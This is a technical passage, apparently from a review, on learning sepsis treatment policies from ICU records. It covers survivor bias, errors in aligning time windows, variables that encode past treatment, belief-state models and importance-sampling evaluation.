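A clinician can discuss this table more easily than a weighted sum. A plausible reason for the kidney class's advice is that damaged kidneys cannot get rid of excess fluid. But assigning a patient to a class requires all 17 measurements and a computer. The smallest class had 81 patients, too few to support precise doses.

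The team's analyses also conflict on class 4. A separate survival model linked more fluid to more deaths in this class, but the dosing model recommended more fluid on day 0. Fluid might help these patients on the first day and harm them later, but with so few patients it is hard to tell.

Ma and colleagues checked their doses on 5,856 eICU patients and found higher mortality when the actual dose was further from the estimated best one. The AI Clinician team had reported a similar pattern. This is weak evidence for the estimated doses because sicker patients get different doses and die more often. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that severity may have affected their results. They also modelled fluid and norepinephrine separately, although the two treatments affect each other, because they had too few patients to study combinations.

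### A few daily decisions or many short windows

The AI Clinician and the two regime studies made different compromises between detail and readability.

| | AI Clinician (2018) | Zhang, Zheng and Liu (2020) | Ma and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per patient | Up to 18, every 4 hours | 3 | 5 |
| Choices | 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor | 2 levels of daily fluid | Any dose, each drug separately |
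| Information used | Current state, one of 750 | Current readings and earlier fluid | Current class and other readings |
| Form of the policy | Table with 750 rows | 3 weighted sums | A dose formula for each day |

With only two choices, each option has data from many patients. In the 2020 study's comparison of actual and recommended treatment, the smallest group on day 1 had 2,455 patients, whereas the AI Clinician had an average of about ten windows for each combination of state and action.

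Each decision covers a whole day. A patient may need two litres in the first six hours and none afterwards, but a daily total cannot specify this. The 2020 study also has no rules for days 2 and 4, although its day-5 score depends on the fluid given on day 4. Adding stages would make the regime more detailed, but each stage needs its own model, and errors in the later models carry over to the earlier ones. The number of possible histories also grows with every stage. A Markov decision process avoids much of this growth by pooling windows from different times.

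### Patients who die before the next stage

Later stages also have fewer patients. In the 2020 study, only 5,919 of the 22,868 patients had a recorded decision on day 5, so the day-5 rule excludes patients who had already died or recovered enough to leave.

Wang and Tom's basic framework assumes that nobody dies or drops out between stages. A patient who dies still has a survival time, but one who dies at 30 hours has no organ-failure score at 48 hours. Park, Lu and Yang (2025) address this problem, known as truncation by death, in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*. They note that 15% of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III die before the 48-hour measurement.

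Comparing only the survivors can make a good treatment look bad. In an invented example, 80 of 100 untreated patients survive, with an average SOFA score of 6. With treatment, the same 80 survive with an average score of 5, and ten very sick patients also survive, with an average score of 15. The average for all 90 survivors is 6.1, so the treatment appears to make organ failure slightly worse, although it saved ten patients and harmed none.

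Park and colleagues instead estimate the outcome for always-survivors, the patients who would live under every possible sequence of treatments. In the example, these are the 80 patients whose average score falls from 6 to 5. Nobody can identify them directly, so the method estimates each patient's chance of belonging to the group and weights patients accordingly. It assumes treatment never kills a patient who would have lived without it, which is hard to accept for fluids because giving too much may cause deaths. It also assumes always-survivors have the same average outcomes as all survivors in the records with the same measurements and treatment.

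Park and colleagues tested the method on the decision to ventilate sepsis patients in MIMIC-III whose initial SOFA score was above 8. They used two time points and weighted sums similar to those of the 2020 study. The learned policy favoured ventilation for older and heavier patients at the first time point, and mostly favoured no ventilation at the second. It came closer to the best estimated value than a policy from a standard method that treats deaths as missing data. But they calculated that best value with their own estimator, which may have favoured their policy. In simulations with 2,000 patients and known correct decisions, their method was only slightly better for always-survivors, with 99.2% of decisions correct compared with 98.7% for the standard method.

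A rule that is best for always-survivors may be wrong for patients whose lives depend on the treatment. Park and colleagues suggest using such a rule only for patients whose estimated chance of being always-survivors is above a threshold such as 95%. Many of the sickest patients would fall below that threshold, so the rule would not cover them.

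## Errors of timing and variables that record past treatment

Nearly every sepsis policy described so far was learned from records that researchers had first sorted into time windows. Errors in this sorting can cause a patient's recorded state before a dose to include the effects of that dose. Variables such as the previous dose or a severity score cause other problems because they look like facts about the patient but partly record what clinicians did.

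### From the chart to 4-hour windows

A patient's chart is a list of events at irregular times. Researchers usually sort these events by clock time into 4-hour windows and reduce each window to one row, as the AI Clinician team did, with average vital signs, total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. They then pair each state with an action.

The timing error usually comes from pairing a window's state with the dose for the same window, because both are in the same row. Nobody can calculate the window's average blood pressure until the window is over, and the clinician chose the dose before then.

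In this invented example, a nurse charts a patient's mean arterial pressure every hour. At 10:00 it is 54 mm Hg, and at 10:10 the nurse starts norepinephrine. By 11:00 the pressure is 76.

| Window | Hourly pressure readings (mm Hg) | Average (mm Hg) | Highest norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | 76, 75, 74, 71 | 74 | 0 |
| 08:00–12:00 | 70, 64, 54, 76 | 66 | 0.10 |
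| 12:00–16:00 | 78, 80, 77, 77 | 78 | 0.10 |

If researchers pair the state and dose in each row, the second row becomes an example of a clinician giving norepinephrine at a pressure of 66. The nurse never saw that pressure, which is an average that includes the reading of 76 produced by the drug. The finished policy would also have to recommend a dose at 08:00, before three of the four readings exist.

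The usual correction is to pair each state with the treatment in the next window, so that every measurement in the state comes before the treatment. The state of 74 from 04:00–08:00 is then paired with the norepinephrine given between 08:00 and 12:00, and the state of 66 with the dose given after 12:00.

### How the error makes a good drug look harmful

The next example, also invented, has 200 patients. Half start a window with a pressure of 55 mm Hg and half with 70. Clinicians give norepinephrine to a random 50 of the 100 patients with low pressure.

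| Pressure at the start | Norepinephrine | Patients | Average pressure over the window | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Yes, and pressure rose | 40 | 70 | 32 (80%) |
| 55 | Yes, but pressure did not rise | 10 | 55 | 3 (30%) |
| 55 | No | 50 | 55 | 30 (60%) |
| 70 | No | 100 | 70 | 90 (90%) |

The drug helps. Of the 50 low-pressure patients who received it, 35 survived (70%), compared with 60% of those who did not. An algorithm that uses the pressure at the start of the window would find this difference.

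If an algorithm instead uses the average over the same window, norepinephrine appears harmful in both states, and the policy would withhold it. Among patients with an average of 70, 80% survived with the drug and 90% without it, because the treated patients had started out much sicker. Among patients with an average of 55, 30% survived with the drug and 60% without it, because the only treated patients in that group were those the drug had failed to help.

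### How common the error is

Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo studied this error in *Off by a beat*, a 2026 article in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found it in 80% of the papers they checked on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment. Some of their own earlier work also had the error. Emory's account does not give the number of papers or list them.

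The team simulated what would happen if hospitals used policies trained on misaligned data. The policies recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states, and simulated mortality did not change. When the team shifted the actions by one window, the learned policy reduced simulated mortality by 8 to 10%.

It is unclear from Emory's account whether the 8 to 10% reduction is relative or absolute. In the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, 22% of simulated patients die under the clinicians' estimated policy. A relative reduction would lower that to about 20%. An absolute reduction of 8 to 10 percentage points would lower it to 12 to 14%, close to the lowest mortality any policy can achieve in the benchmark. Either figure describes simulated patients, so although it supports the claim that misalignment makes policies worse, it does not predict how many lives a corrected policy would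 save.

Tang and colleagues also warn that the error stays hidden if researchers prepare the test data in the same way as the training data. The policy then gets a good score on records that contain the same mistake. Testing on a second hospital's database, which is normally a strong check, would not reveal the problem if researchers prepared both databases with the same code.

### What the correction leaves unsolved

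For the patient above, the corrected data link the start of norepinephrine with a state in which the blood pressure is 74. The reading of 54 that prompted the nurse to start the drug is now in the next state. The record therefore seems to show a clinician giving norepinephrine to a patient with adequate pressure, whose pressure then fell.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this reversal happens with insulin. In the records of 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients who received continuous insulin infusions, they looked for high or low glucose readings that were followed by a matching change in the infusion. After they grouped the records into windows and applied the one-window correction, cause and effect appeared in reverse order in more than 70% of these pairs. The reversal was already common with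 1-hour windows and became more common with longer ones.

This happens because clinicians react quickly. Half of the insulin increases came within 14 minutes of the high reading. If the reading is equally likely to fall at any point in the window, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same window 77% of the time with one-hour windows and 94% of the time with four-hour windows. Vasopressor decisions may be reversed about as often, since nurses can change these infusions within minutes, but the study did not measure them.

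### Shorter windows

Shorter windows separate more of these events. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 earlier sepsis studies, ten of which used only 4-hour windows. They trained policies with windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, using the corrected pairing of states and actions.

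A policy that acts every hour is hard to compare with one that acts every four hours, because each would normally be scored on data with its own window length. Sun and Tang translated the actions so that they could score every policy on every version of the data. To score a 4-hour policy on 1-hour data, they counted its recommendation, such as a certain level of fluid, as applying to each of the four hours. To score a 1-hour policy on 4-hour data, they assumed it would repeat its first recommendation for the whole window, since the 4-hour records contained no intermediate states.

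The table gives results for the more stable of the two training methods. A score of 100 means every patient survives, and the clinicians' score is 94.1. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate.

| Policy's window length | Score on 1-hour data | Effective sample size | Score on 4-hour data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
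| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the 1-hour and 2-hour policies had the best and most stable performance overall, but the evidence for this is thin. On the 4-hour data, the 95% confidence interval of every policy includes the clinicians' score. On the 1-hour data, only the 2-hour policy's interval lies above the clinicians' score, by 0.03 points. The highest score in the table, 97.6, has an effective sample size of only 26, although the test set had about 2,760 stays. The ranking also changed with the other training method.

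Only 5.9% of patients in this cohort died, partly because the study followed them for 80 hours at most, so no policy could have improved much on the clinicians' results. Short windows also make evaluation harder, because a policy that decides every hour has more chances to differ from the clinicians, and fewer patients will have received the treatment it would have chosen. The study's clearest result may be that the length of the window changes the policy, which is a reason to distrust a tree tested with only one length.

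### Keeping the original times

Researchers can also leave each decision at the time when it happened. This requires a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time until the next decision is part of the model. The update for a Q-value then discounts the future by the time that actually passed:

target = r + γ^Δt × V(next state)

Here r is the reward collected until the next decision, V is the value of the next state, and Δt is the time between the two decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the value of a state reached after three hours is multiplied by 0.970, and the value of one reached after 30 minutes by 0.995.

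*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) shows how to convert existing offline methods to semi-Markov form and applies three of them to dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The method that keeps the policy close to recorded practice worked best on small or noisy datasets. Few researchers have used semi-Markov methods. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline reinforcement learning. In 43 of them, the researchers had regrouped the data into regular intervals, and only one of the other seven modelled irregular decision times.

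Frost and colleagues tested the effect of regrouping data from 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They trained an algorithm to act as a competent but imperfect clinician who adjusted insulin at irregular times. They then trained three learning methods on the resulting records, once with the original timing and once after regrouping.

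With 4-hour windows, all three methods did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same methods trained on the original data. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the original data, but on the data regrouped into windows it overestimated the policies' returns, predicting values 1.5 to 3 times higher than they achieved in the simulator.

This is stronger evidence than a score from past records, because the researchers could run each policy in the simulator and see the result. The finding may not fully apply to sepsis. The virtual clinician acted at random times, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse. The simulator also tracks only a few quantities, such as glucose, insulin and meals, so averaging may remove more of the useful information than it would in intensive-care records with dozens of measurements.

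Clinicians would consult a tree learned with the original times whenever they were about to make a decision, and each leaf might need to include how soon to check again.

### When a split on the previous dose encodes a habit

Even with perfect timing, some variables describe the care as much as the patient. Suppose an algorithm produced this invented tree.

```
Did the patient receive more than 250 mL of fluid in the last 4 hours?
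|
+-- Yes: LEAF A  500 mL fluid
+-- No:  LEAF B  no fluid
```

Clinicians often leave an infusion running until someone has a reason to stop it. If they gave fluid in 80% of the windows that followed a window with fluid, and in 15% of the others, a tree that imitates them would learn to split on fluid in the previous window, even if the fluid did not help. Two patients with the same blood pressure, lactate and urine output would then get opposite advice because a doctor had started an infusion for only one of them. A reader could take the split to mean that patients who needed fluid recently still need it, when it may only reflect the clinicians' habit.

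The tree also never stops giving fluid to a patient who enters leaf A. The patient receives 500 mL, which is above the 250 mL threshold for leaf A, so they are in leaf A again four hours later and receive three litres a day. In the hospital records, clinicians eventually turned the infusion off, often for reasons that the tree does not include.

Researchers usually keep policies trained to improve survival close to what clinicians did, so if clinicians' doses follow the previous dose, the policies' doses will tend to as well. Trees that describe clinicians' usual treatment often split first on previous treatment for the same reason.

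Removing the previous dose does not solve the problem. When Lu and colleagues left out past treatment, their policy gave a vasopressor in every window. It is better to check the splits below the one on the previous dose. If the branch for patients who recently had fluid then tests for signs of overload, such as worsening oxygen levels, the tree is using the previous dose as context. If the branch leads straight to a recommendation, the tree is probably continuing whatever was already happening.

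### Fluid balance, severity scores and test orders

Cumulative fluid balance is the total fluid a patient has received minus the total lost, mostly as urine. A balance of +6 litres on the third day might mean that the kidneys are failing, or that they work and clinicians gave a lot of fluid. A threshold on this variable groups these patients together, although they need different treatment.

The SOFA score has a similar problem because part of it measures treatment. A patient with a mean arterial pressure below 70 mm Hg and no vasopressor gets 1 point for circulation. A patient on norepinephrine gets 3 points at doses up to 0.1 µg/kg/min and 4 points above that, whatever the pressure. A patient with a pressure of 80 on a dose of 0.12 therefore scores 3 points more for circulation than an untreated patient with a pressure of 62.

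Variables that record past treatment can make a tree's recommendations circular. Suppose a tree recommends a high vasopressor dose when the SOFA score is 10 or more. The circulation part of SOFA counts vasopressor use, so some patients reach 10 only because they are already on the drug. The rule therefore partly reflects earlier treatment, even though a clinician may read it as giving the sickest patients the most support. If the score and the dose come from the same time window, starting the drug raises the score that appears to justify it. Researchers can test for this by recalculating the score without its circulation part and refitting the tree.

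The presence of a test result also indicates higher risk, even before its value is known, because clinicians order tests when they are worried. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, clinicians are worried about 300, of whom 40% die, and not worried about the other 700, of whom 10% die. They measure lactate in 240 of the first group and 70 of the second. Among the 310 patients with a lactate result, 33% die, compared with 13% of those without one.

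An algorithm can use whether a patient was tested even if the tree has no split on that variable. If researchers fill every missing lactate with a typical value such as 2.1 mmol/L, the tree can identify untested patients with one split at 2.05 and another at 2.15. Thresholds that close together make no medical sense, so they are a reason to check how the researchers filled the gaps. The rule would fail in a hospital that measures lactate in every patient with sepsis, because having a result there would not help distinguish patients by risk.

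### A perfect score from the previous fluid dose

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, by Dennis Gross, gives a clear example of a policy that relied on past treatment. Gross studied the ICU-Sepsis benchmark with a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event in a model. Survival in the benchmark ranges from 63.3% under the worst possible policy to 87.5% under the best.

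Gross then trained a neural network to choose among the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor based on 47 variables. The network first learned to copy the best policy, then trained in the simulated environment, where a safety filter replaced any choice that was not optimal. Simulated patients treated by the network survived 87.5% of the time, the best possible rate. The network recommended no treatment in 32% of states and the highest fluid level without a vasopressor in 20%. Over half of simulated patients received the highest fluid level without a vasopressor at some point.

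A standard evaluation would have stopped at the network's perfect score and missed its reliance on previous doses. Gross exposed this reliance by removing inputs one at a time, and also shuffled the values of each variable to see which one changed the network's choices most. In 93.4% of states, it was the fluid dose from the last four hours. Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the condition of the patient's organs, and that this could fail outside the benchmark.

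The benchmark may encourage this, because it allows only treatments that clinicians often used in a state. If clinicians who had just given a lot of fluid usually gave more, the best allowed treatment in a state would often be close to the previous dose. The network could then be optimal in the benchmark and still have learned mostly the clinicians' habit. The variable's high ranking also does not show whether the network gives more or less fluid after a large dose, and giving less would be reasonable.

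The variable would be even more misleading if the state and the action came from the same window, because "fluid in the last four hours" would then be the dose the policy is supposed to choose. Gross describes the variable as the dose from the previous window. The benchmark inherited its data preparation from the AI Clinician, so that description is right only if the AI Clinician's preparation kept the two windows apart.

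### Checking the data behind a tree

Someone reading a tree can see when it splits on the previous dose, and can question a severity score if they know how it is calculated. Misaligned windows are much harder to notice because they can produce thresholds that look reasonable. In the first example, the nurse acted at a pressure of 54 mm Hg, but the misaligned row records 66. If many patients were like this one, a tree fitted to such rows might recommend norepinephrine below about 66. A clinician would probably accept this threshold, because the usual target is 65, and could not tell that it came from averaging readings before and after the drug.

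If the state includes the fluid dose from the same time window as the action, a tree can reproduce every choice clinicians made among five fluid levels using four thresholds on that variable alone. Near-perfect agreement with clinicians from such a simple tree is a warning sign of this timing error.

The one-window correction is more likely to produce a rule that looks wrong to a reader. It can link norepinephrine to a pressure of 74, as in the example, and a clinician would question a leaf that starts the drug at that level. But the clinician would not know whether the algorithm had found a real benefit or had missed the low reading that came later in the window.

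Other checks need the data as well as the tree. Researchers can print the original events of a few stays, with clock times, next to the rows that the algorithm received. A clinician who sees a reading from 11:00 in the state for a drug started at 10:10 will recognise the mistake. Researchers can also refit the tree after shifting the actions by one window or changing the window length, and see whether the thresholds move. These checks depend on accurate recorded times, but staff do not always enter events when they happen. If a nurse starts a drug at 10:10 and charts it at 10:40, a reading taken between those times can appear to come before the drug even though the drug had already changed it.

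## Inferring the patient's hidden condition from history

A split on the previous dose may only copy clinicians' habits, but a patient's history also contains information that the current readings lack, such as whether blood pressure rose after the last bolus (a dose of fluid given quickly). Two patients with the same readings and the same total fluid can have responded differently to that bolus, and another is more likely to help the one whose pressure rose.

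Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, give three more reasons why one window may not be enough. Researchers may have left out important measurements, the readings contain errors, and staff take them at irregular intervals.

A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) models the patient's true condition as a hidden state, which changes with treatment as in an ordinary MDP. Clinicians see only observations, such as blood pressure, whose probabilities depend on that state. The policy therefore chooses treatment based on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given all observations and treatments so far. If the model is correct, the belief contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the next decision.

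### Updating a belief

In this invented example, a patient either responds to fluid or does not, and the starting probability of being a responder is 0.6. After a bolus, blood pressure rises in 70% of responders and 20% of non-responders.

| State | Belief before the bolus | Chance that pressure rises | Belief × chance | Belief if pressure rises | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
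| Responder | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Non-responder | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The products add up to 0.50, the overall chance of a rise. Dividing 0.42 by 0.50 gives the new belief of 0.84. The general formula also allows the state to change:

new belief(s′) ∝ P(observation | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief(s)

The sum runs over the states the patient could have been in before treatment a, and ∝ means the results still have to be divided by their total. In the example the state stays the same, so the sum is the old belief. A real patient's response can fade as the vessels fill. If 30% of responders stopped responding after the first bolus, the belief would fall from 0.84 to 0.59 before the next bolus.

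### A tree that splits on a belief

This invented tree uses the belief as one of its questions.

```
Is mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg?
|
+-- Yes: Is the probability of responding to fluid 0.5 or more?
|     +-- Yes: LEAF A  500 mL fluid
|     +-- No:  LEAF B  no fluid, norepinephrine 0.05 µg/kg/min
|
+-- No:  LEAF C  no change in treatment
```

The belief for the patient above starts at 0.6, and the patient gets a bolus. If pressure rises and later falls below 65 again, the belief is 0.84 and the tree recommends more fluid. If pressure does not rise, the belief is 0.36 and the tree switches to norepinephrine.

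A clinician can read the blood pressure on the monitor, but not the probability that the patient will respond to fluid. To check that probability, they would need its starting value, the rates at which pressure rises in responders and non-responders, and the size and timing of the change that counts as a rise. Each of these can change the advice. With a starting value of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the tree would never recommend a first bolus. If a nurse increased norepinephrine during the bolus, pressure might rise in 70% of non-responders, the same rate as in responders. The rise would then be uninformative, and the probability should stay at 0.6.

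The clinician would also need evidence that the probability is labelled correctly. Clinicians can test for a response to fluids by raising the patient's legs, which moves blood towards the heart, and measuring whether the heart pumps more. If researchers did this in 50 patients whose estimated probability of responding was about 0.84, around 42 should respond. If only 30 did, the label would be misleading, even if the tree's advice was good.

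In this example, a simple count can replace the belief. The odds that the patient is a responder start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Each success (a rise in pressure) multiplies them by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. For the first six boluses, the belief is below 0.5 exactly when failures outnumber successes, which a clinician could check against the chart. The count is no longer exact if the patient's response changes over time, because recent boluses should then matter more.

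### Hidden states without names

Li and colleagues replaced the AI Clinician's 750 clusters with a recurrent neural network that reads a stay one hour at a time and updates its memory, a list of numbers. They trained it on MIMIC-III, using 63 variables per hour, to predict the next hour's readings from this memory and the current treatment. A second network then uses the memory to choose exact doses of fluid and vasopressor. The memory serves as a belief, but its numbers are not probabilities of medical conditions, and the team gave them no clinical meaning.

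The policy scored higher than the clinicians and the original AI Clinician under three off-policy evaluation methods. It also scored higher than a version without the separate training to predict readings. This suggests the memory is useful to the policy, but not that it corresponds to anything a clinician would recognise.

The team also asked three intensive-care consultants to choose doses for 10 patients from the records and to state how uncertain they were. The table shows how often doses from other sources fell within the consultants' ranges.

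| | Recorded treatment | AI Clinician | Li and colleagues' policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of consultants whose range included the fluid dose | 58% | 62% | 64% |
| Average share whose range included the vasopressor dose | 70% | 47% | 64% |
| Fluid doses outside all three ranges | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Vasopressor doses outside all three ranges | 3% | 23% | 3% |

The new policy's vasopressor doses were much closer to the consultants' than the AI Clinician's were, partly because the team trained the policy to stay near clinicians' recorded choices. Li and colleagues call the comparison a small pilot, and it tested the doses, not the hidden state behind them.

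A model with only a few hidden states is easier to inspect. *POPCORN* (Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2020) uses five hidden states to model 10,142 MIMIC-III stays with low blood pressure. Its policy chooses among 20 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every hour, based on nine measurements such as blood pressure, lactate and urine output. The reward is highest when the next blood pressure is 65 mm Hg or more. Unlike most sepsis models, it does not require researchers to fill in missing readings, because it updates its belief about the patient's hidden state using only the measurements that staff took.

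The usual way to build such a model is to first find the states that best explain the readings, then find the best policy for those states. Futoma and colleagues show how this can fail in a game with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Each time the player listens, they get a noisy clue about the tiger's location and a clearer but unrelated signal. A model limited to two states uses them to represent the clearer signal, because this explains more of the data, so the player learns nothing about the tiger. In intensive care, a model could similarly use its few states to represent variation that is irrelevant to treatment.

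POPCORN therefore fits the states to two goals at once:

score = how well the model explains the readings + λ × the policy's estimated value

The weight λ sets the balance. For the real patients, the team also subtracted a penalty when the estimated value depended on too few of them.

| Goal used to fit the five states | How the states differed in blood pressure | Forecasts up to 12 hours ahead |
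|---|---|---|
| Explain the readings only | Very similar, so most patients would get similar treatment | Best overall |
| Maximise estimated value only | Far apart | Sometimes wrong by several orders of magnitude |
| Both (POPCORN) | In between | Often close to the best when λ was small |

Futoma and colleagues also tested whether the states were useful for another goal. They kept the states, replaced the blood pressure reward with one that penalised high lactate, and computed a new policy. POPCORN's states worked reasonably well for the new goal, but the states fitted only for value did much worse.

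These checks show that the states carry information about the patient's future readings, but not that any state is a medical condition. The team plotted the blood pressure, lactate, heart rate and urine output associated with each state, but did not name the states or report that clinicians had reviewed them. The states would be hard to name because the typical readings in each one also depend on the last treatment. With five states and 20 treatments, each measurement has 100 distributions. Patients received no treatment in about 85% of the hourly windows, so the 95 distributions for the other 19 treatments are estimated from the remaining 15%.

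### States named in advance

*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues, 2023) uses its method, INTERPOLE, to model how doctors decided whether to order an MRI brain scan for patients with suspected Alzheimer's disease. The method starts with three states that doctors already use: normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. INTERPOLE describes the doctors' decisions and does not try to improve them, and the study did not apply it to intensive care.

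INTERPOLE jointly estimates how doctors update their beliefs after each test and which beliefs lead them to order a scan. The beliefs do not have to be correct. In one experiment, a simulated doctor overestimated a test's accuracy and declared a patient healthy at about 90% confidence. INTERPOLE recovered that threshold, while a method that first estimated the test's true accuracy put it at about 70%.

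The team had to give the algorithm the doctor's starting belief, because different combinations of starting belief and test accuracy could explain the same behaviour. In the fluid example, a doctor who starts with a belief of 0.4 and thinks that pressure rises in only 9% of non-responders also reaches 0.84 after one rise. A record of what the doctor did next could not distinguish this doctor from the one who started at 0.6.

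With real patients, nobody had recorded the doctors' beliefs, so the team could check only the predicted decisions. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that the model gives a higher scan probability to a visit where the doctor ordered a scan than to one where the doctor did not. Guessing scores 50%. INTERPOLE scored 60% and a recurrent network 61%, so the readable model lost little accuracy, but neither explained most of the decisions.

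Nine clinicians compared ways of displaying a patient's history, and all preferred a plot of the changing beliefs to a list of tests and results. Their preference is evidence that the plot is easy to read, but it does not show that the beliefs are right. One clinician thought the plot best illustrated the claim that an MRI had revealed a patient's impairment, but considered the claim false because the patient's cognitive test score had already shown the decline. Another objected that cognitive function is a continuum and that the three states are points along it.

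INTERPOLE could still make some written guidelines more precise. For example, Hüyük and colleagues describe a decision tree that tells doctors to order a further test if there is a "significant risk" of disease. INTERPOLE can estimate the probability of disease at which doctors actually order the test, and the tree can then use that probability as its threshold.

### Adding history to an ordinary tree

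A simpler approach is to give an ordinary tree a few summaries of the patient's history, such as the last treatment and running totals. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) compared such summaries in four medical settings. One was sepsis, with 20,932 MIMIC-III patients and the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations. The table shows how well each model predicted the clinicians' choices.

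| Information given to the model | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Current measurements | Decision tree | 78.2% |
| Last treatment | Decision tree | 90.6% |
| Totals of earlier measurements and treatments | Decision tree | 85.2% |
| Current measurements and last treatment | Decision tree | 92.1% |
| The same, plus totals | Decision tree | 92.3% |
| The same, plus the two previous windows | Decision tree | 92.6% |
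| Full history | Recurrent decision tree | 77.0% |
| Full history | Recurrent neural network | 95.7% |

The recurrent decision tree follows the design of *POETREE*, whose trees use both current observations and medical history. The recurrent tree did worse than an ordinary tree that used only the current measurements. With a few summaries added, the ordinary tree came within about three points of the neural network.

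Most of the gain came from the last treatment, and the other summaries added only half a point. Because clinicians often repeat the last dose, a model can score well on average but predict poorly when treatment changes. Matsson and colleagues found that the last treatment alone predicted poorly early in the stay and better later. A simple model using only the last treatment also did worse for patients whose condition was changing quickly, scoring about 10% below a network with the full history, compared with about 7% below for more stable patients. Adding current measurements, totals and two earlier windows reduced the gap to 2–3% in both groups.

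Summaries of a patient's history can also make a tree harder to read. In a 2025 paper, Matsson and colleagues show a tree for rheumatoid arthritis that splits repeatedly on the previous drug and then uses many of the same criteria in each branch. They suggest using one tree to predict whether the treatment changes and another to predict the new treatment. A reader can then see what prompts a change without working through the branches that continue the old treatment.

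These results concern what clinicians did. None of these studies tested whether a belief or a simple summary better predicts how patients respond to treatment, so ordinary trees' better scores do not show that hidden states are unnecessary for choosing treatment. Neither approach can recover facts that clinicians knew but never recorded. Matsson (2025) notes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* that no statistical test can confirm that a state includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

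### Is a hidden state more than a convenience?

An algorithm set to divide patients into five states will do so whether or not five conditions exist. In POPCORN, for example, the same records produced different states depending on λ, the weight given to the policy's value. Calling one of these states "fluid responder" would suggest that it is a real condition of the patient, when a different λ might have removed it.

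Futoma and colleagues set aside questions of cause and effect because they treat POMDPs "solely as a convenient way to summarize trajectory histories". Such a summary can still improve decisions. They tested POPCORN with five states on a sepsis simulator that has 1,440, so the learned states could not have matched the true ones. Even so, its policy was clearly better than the two-stage one, which barely beat random treatment, although no method came close to the best possible policy.

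Hüyük and colleagues reply that their states describe the doctors' reasoning, not the disease. If doctors think in terms of normal functioning, impairment and dementia, a model of their decisions can reasonably use those categories, even if the disease is a continuum. They also say that the method gives an account of how the doctors effectively behave and does not identify anyone's real intentions. This is a fair defence of a model that describes decisions, but not of a policy that recommends treatment, because the policy's states have to predict how the patient's body will respond.

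Clinicians can test a state such as "responds to fluid" by measuring the response at the bedside. Without such a test, the label may do harm. Suppose two boluses fail to raise a patient's pressure, and the model's estimated probability that the patient responds to fluid falls to 0.17. Six hours later the patient starts to bleed and needs fluid, but a model that treats response as permanent still labels them a probable non-responder. The plain summary "two boluses, no rise in pressure, six hours ago" gives a clinician the same evidence and shows that it may be out of date.

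## Estimating a policy's value from patients who were treated otherwise

Researchers have to estimate a policy's value by off-policy evaluation, whether the policy splits on blood pressure or on a belief about the patient's state. Some methods give more weight to patients who happened to receive the treatment the policy recommends. Others use the records to estimate what would have happened under different doses.

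### Reweighting the patients

Suppose the target policy gives norepinephrine to everyone. The invented records below hold 200 patients, with one decision each.

| Patients | Number | Received norepinephrine | Of these, survived | Weight of each treated patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 100 | 20 | 18 (90%) | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| Severely ill | 100 | 80 | 48 (60%) | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |

Of the 100 treated patients, 66 survived. This is too low an estimate for the policy, because clinicians mostly treated the severely ill. The policy would treat both groups in full, so survival would be the average of 90% and 60%, or 75%. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by weighting each patient:

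w = π(a | s) / b(a | s)

Here π is the probability that the target policy gives treatment a in state s, and b is the probability that clinicians do. Untreated patients get a weight of zero, because the policy would never leave them untreated. The estimate is (18 × 5 + 48 × 1.25) / 200 = 75%.

With several decisions, the probability of a patient's whole recorded course is a product. It contains the probability of each treatment and the probability of each change in the patient's condition. The changes depend on the patient's body, so for the same state and treatment they are equally likely under both policies, and they cancel in the ratio. Only the treatments remain:

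w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / b(a_T | s_T)]

Importance sampling needs accurate behaviour probabilities, overlap, and a state that includes everything that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the outcome. It does not need a model of how patients respond to treatment.

The basic method divides the weighted outcomes by the number of patients. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides them by the sum of the weights:

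IS = (1/N) × Σ wᵢRᵢ

WIS = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

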